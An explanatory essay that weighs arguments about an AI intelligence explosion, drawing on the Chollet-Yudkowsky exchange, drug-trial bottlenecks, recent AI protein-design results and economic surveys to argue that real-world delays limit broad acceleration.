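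Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems have no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns. His example is a coin with an unknown bias. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

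$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a chance of heads of about two thirds. It soon does almost as well as a method given the bias from the start, and it is more general in the sense that it works for any bias. A method that can also detect alternating heads and tails is more general still. Yudkowsky is clearly right that the theorem has no bearing on how capable an AI could become in our world.

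Chollet next argued that intelligence depends on experience. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and he noted that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky answered that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, and that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. Yudkowsky's reply is logically sound, and it defeats the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

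But his main example was AlphaGo Zero, which went from nothing to far beyond human level at Go in three days by playing against itself. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so the program could play millions of games in that time. No AI can run millions of trials of an Alzheimer's drug in three days. The example is therefore good evidence about problems with a perfect simulator but weak evidence about other problems.

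Chollet also argued that if brains determined what people could achieve, those with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly alike, and that John von Neumann's career can't show what a brain a hundred times the normal size would do, because he didn't have one. Similarly, he argued, the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee would not have shown that humans could never reach the Moon.

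This reply succeeds against any attempt to set a limit on AI from the range of human ability. But the chimpanzee comparison proves less than Yudkowsky wanted, because people 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do and didn't build rockets either. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with means such as tools. The difference between us and chimpanzees required better brains, but most of the difference between us and our ancestors came from techne, which took thousands of years to build up.

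This is the strongest part of Chollet's case, though it applies less to an AI than to a human genius, because an AI starts with much of our written culture and can pass on what it learns by copying, while every child has to learn from the beginning. But an AI still lacks the knowledge that nobody has written down or measured.

Chollet's claim about civilisation fares worse. He thought that only civilisation as a whole could build a superhuman AI, and that a single AI would be no more able to build its successor than a single person is. Yudkowsky pointed out that Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero each outdid everything civilisation had achieved at one game. He also recalled that Garry Kasparov once beat a team of thousands of chess players, advised by four masters. Minds evidently don't add up well when they have to coordinate by talking. (This is awkward for forecasts that rely on huge numbers of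 AI copies, unless the copies communicate much better than people do.)

Chollet wrote that self-improving systems are everywhere, from armies to investments, and that bottlenecks always keep their progress linear or S-shaped. Yudkowsky answered with a graph of world output, which has grown exponentially. That refutes Chollet's general claim, but bottlenecks can still slow growth, and world output has grown by only a few per cent a year with all of them in place. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies but gave no evidence for this in his reply.

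Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology, AI progress might speed up only 50-fold. By Amdahl's law, this means that about 2% of the original research time went to work that faster thinking can't shorten. That share seems low even for AI research, which depends heavily on experimental compute, and it is much larger in medicine.

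### A drug that takes ten years

Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI makes the design instant, the drug arrives after eight years instead of ten, so the whole process is 1.25 times as fast. A more intelligent designer cannot shorten the process further, because no design time is left.

Most drug candidates fail, and AI could change how often they do. Suppose one candidate in ten works, candidates succeed or fail independently, and every test takes eight years whatever the result. If every candidate in a round fails, the company starts another round.

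| How the company works | Average wait for a working drug |
|---|---|
| One candidate at a time, each taking two years to design | 100 years |
| One at a time, instant design | 80 years |
| Ten at a time, instant design | 12 years |
| One at a time, instant design, half of candidates work | 16 years |
| Ten at a time, instant design, half of candidates work | 8 years |
| As above, but the test takes four years | 4 years |

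Real trials often stop early when a drug fails, so the table exaggerates the long waits. Even so, parallel trials and better candidates save far more time than fast design does. Parallel trials mainly require money and patients, though AI could supply enough good candidates to make them worthwhile. Parallel trials also help much less if all ten drugs target the same suspected cause of a disease, because they may all fail for the same reason.

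Neither improvement can get the wait below eight years. Shortening it further requires a shorter test, which means predicting the final result from an earlier sign. Trials of HIV drugs became much shorter once regulators accepted the amount of virus in the blood as evidence, instead of waiting to see who fell ill or died. Researchers first had to establish that patients with less virus lived longer. AI could look for similar signs in the records of past trials and test its predictions on old trials whose results it hadn't seen.

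The search for delayed harm is the hardest part of drug testing to shorten. If a new kind of drug causes damage after five years, somebody has to take it for five years before the damage appears. A good enough model of the body might predict the damage, but doctors would have little reason to trust the model on a kind of drug whose effects it had never correctly predicted.

However, biology accounts for only part of the eight years. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, helped by years of earlier research on related viruses. The United States authorised the vaccine that December. Thinking time was already a tiny part of the total, as Kelly would expect. But testing was also far quicker than usual, because companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, governments paid for manufacturing before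 the results were in, and so many people were catching the disease that the trials produced results quickly. Adoption then took longer because some people waited months for a dose and others refused one.

### Proteins from a language model

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that AI has progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work. Yudkowsky had asked Chollet why an AI that mastered protein design would still need the rest of the economy when it could build its own molecular machinery. There is now some evidence on whether AI can master protein design.

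On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets, as many drugs do. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), specialised biology models still supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The news report compares the result with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different sets of targets.

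A success rate of 11% is enough for many purposes. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. At 19%, it needs 11 designs for the same chance. The laboratory can test either number in one batch, so the lower rate adds some expense but almost no time. However, an average rate can include targets that are much harder. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report, lists 18 successes for one target and one for another. If each target received an equal share of the designs, the hardest one would need about 150 designs for the same 90% chance.

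The models did better when they started from something that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 70% of the 182 new versions attached to their target. On a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has yet confirmed those designs in a laboratory.

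Binding is only one step towards a medicine. As oaoage notes, researchers still have to test whether such a protein binds only to its target, stays stable, does anything useful in the body and is safe. In the drug example, OpenAI's result applies to the two years of design. It could make candidates cheaper and more plentiful, which matters if companies can afford to test more of them, but it doesn't shorten the trials.

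AI can speed up some laboratory work too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 chose experiments to find a cheaper way of producing a protein outside living cells. Only two of the 480 plates it designed had basic flaws. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, several of which ended up in the best recipes. All the results come from one protein and one production system, but they suggest that biology can move somewhat closer to the pace of software when a reaction is quick and a robot can measure the result, conditions that trials in patients don't meet.

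### Narrow skills are enough for the loop

AI could therefore become much better at AI research while medicine or engineering gained little. Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model of self-improvement. They divide ability into a narrow capability, $C_1$, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad capability, $C_2$, which raises economic output. Better algorithms may improve both, but only $C_1$ speeds up the search for still better algorithms. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is therefore the same as in their basic model, with $C_1$ in place of $C$, and broad capability doesn't appear in it at all. Broad capability accelerates too only if

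$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d \log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d \log A} > 1$$

The extra term measures whether algorithms become more or less useful for broad capability as they improve. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so algorithms are accelerating, and each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes broad capability 0.3% less responsive to further rises. The three terms then add up to 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, algorithms are improving 58% faster than at the start, but broad capability is improving about 21% more slowly.

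This is a more exact version of Chalmers's warning that a self-amplifying capacity might grow explosively without similar growth in the capacities people care about. The responsiveness could fall if broad capability needs data that are slow to collect, such as clinical trial results. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace covers only well-specified tasks, so the acceleration could be purely narrow.

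Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect faster progress in algorithms, software, games and mathematics, perhaps with breakthroughs in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. They also call the clean division between $C_1$ and $C_2$ a strong simplification. For example, an AI that only tries to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

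Narrow progress also has to pay for itself. An AI that gets better only at improving algorithms earns little directly, so it contributes little to the economic loop. But some narrow skills, especially programming, sell well, so narrow progress can still help pay for chips.

### More code, slightly more software

Programming is a good place to look for other delays, because it needs no laboratory and AI is unusually good at it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?", September 2026).

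By Kwa's formula, a 2.8-fold increase in code yields about 1.3 times the output if coding makes up roughly a quarter of the work. The exact share means little, since the 180% increase is the top of a range, but most of the work of a release is plausibly in deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks. Better AI could plausibly narrow the gap between code and releases by taking over more of this work. The gap between releases and downloads arises because users have limited time and may already have a program that does the job, and better AI can't give them more time.

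Businesses show a similar lag. In "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), McKinsey reported that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a per cent a year.

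These figures are evidence against a large economic effect so far, but they are crude. McKinsey's 37% is a share of companies, so it would stay the same if those companies gained ten times as much. Competition can also pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that generative AI is worth far more to its users than its sellers earn in revenue, and none of that value would appear in a survey about profits. Executives' forecasts are also a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, because they mostly reflect experience with AI that hasn't gone through one.

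### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a general explanation for such delays in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity, which transformed industry but took decades to do it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products each have their own pace. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

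Most of their argument is about adoption, but part of it is about discovery. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so AI can learn it only by doing the work, and people will limit how fast it practises because its mistakes have real consequences. Self-driving cars, for example, had to build up experience on real roads over many years.

technologik, in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, imagines someone who tells an AI to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The AI pays another AI to build a data centre, which pays a third to mine the copper, and so on, until 99.9% of the trade is between machines. Nothing has to wait for human shoppers. But the project still has to deal with biology, power grids, the law and people's judgements about acceptable risk, and technologik regards these limits as structural, so that faster model development would not remove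 them.

The causes on the list have different remedies. Better predictions might reduce the delay from biology, which is a delay in discovery. Delays from law and caution depend on what people decide. The Covid vaccines showed that governments can shorten these delays quickly when they want to, but a more intelligent AI would not necessarily make them want to.

In "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), members of the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI is already spreading faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, because doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. An AI that could do a manager's or an engineer's whole job could also do much of the reorganising, whereas an electric motor couldn't help to redesign the factory.

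The business surveys of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since many people use AI but few firms report much change. However, the surveys cover AI that still needs people to direct it, while the main disagreement is about AI that can work without direction. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics agreed that AI able to do essentially everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they disagreed about how likely that was.

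Slow adoption in the wider economy would slow an intelligence explosion only indirectly, by leaving AI companies less revenue to spend on chips. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends, without persuading a hospital to adopt it or a regulator to approve it.
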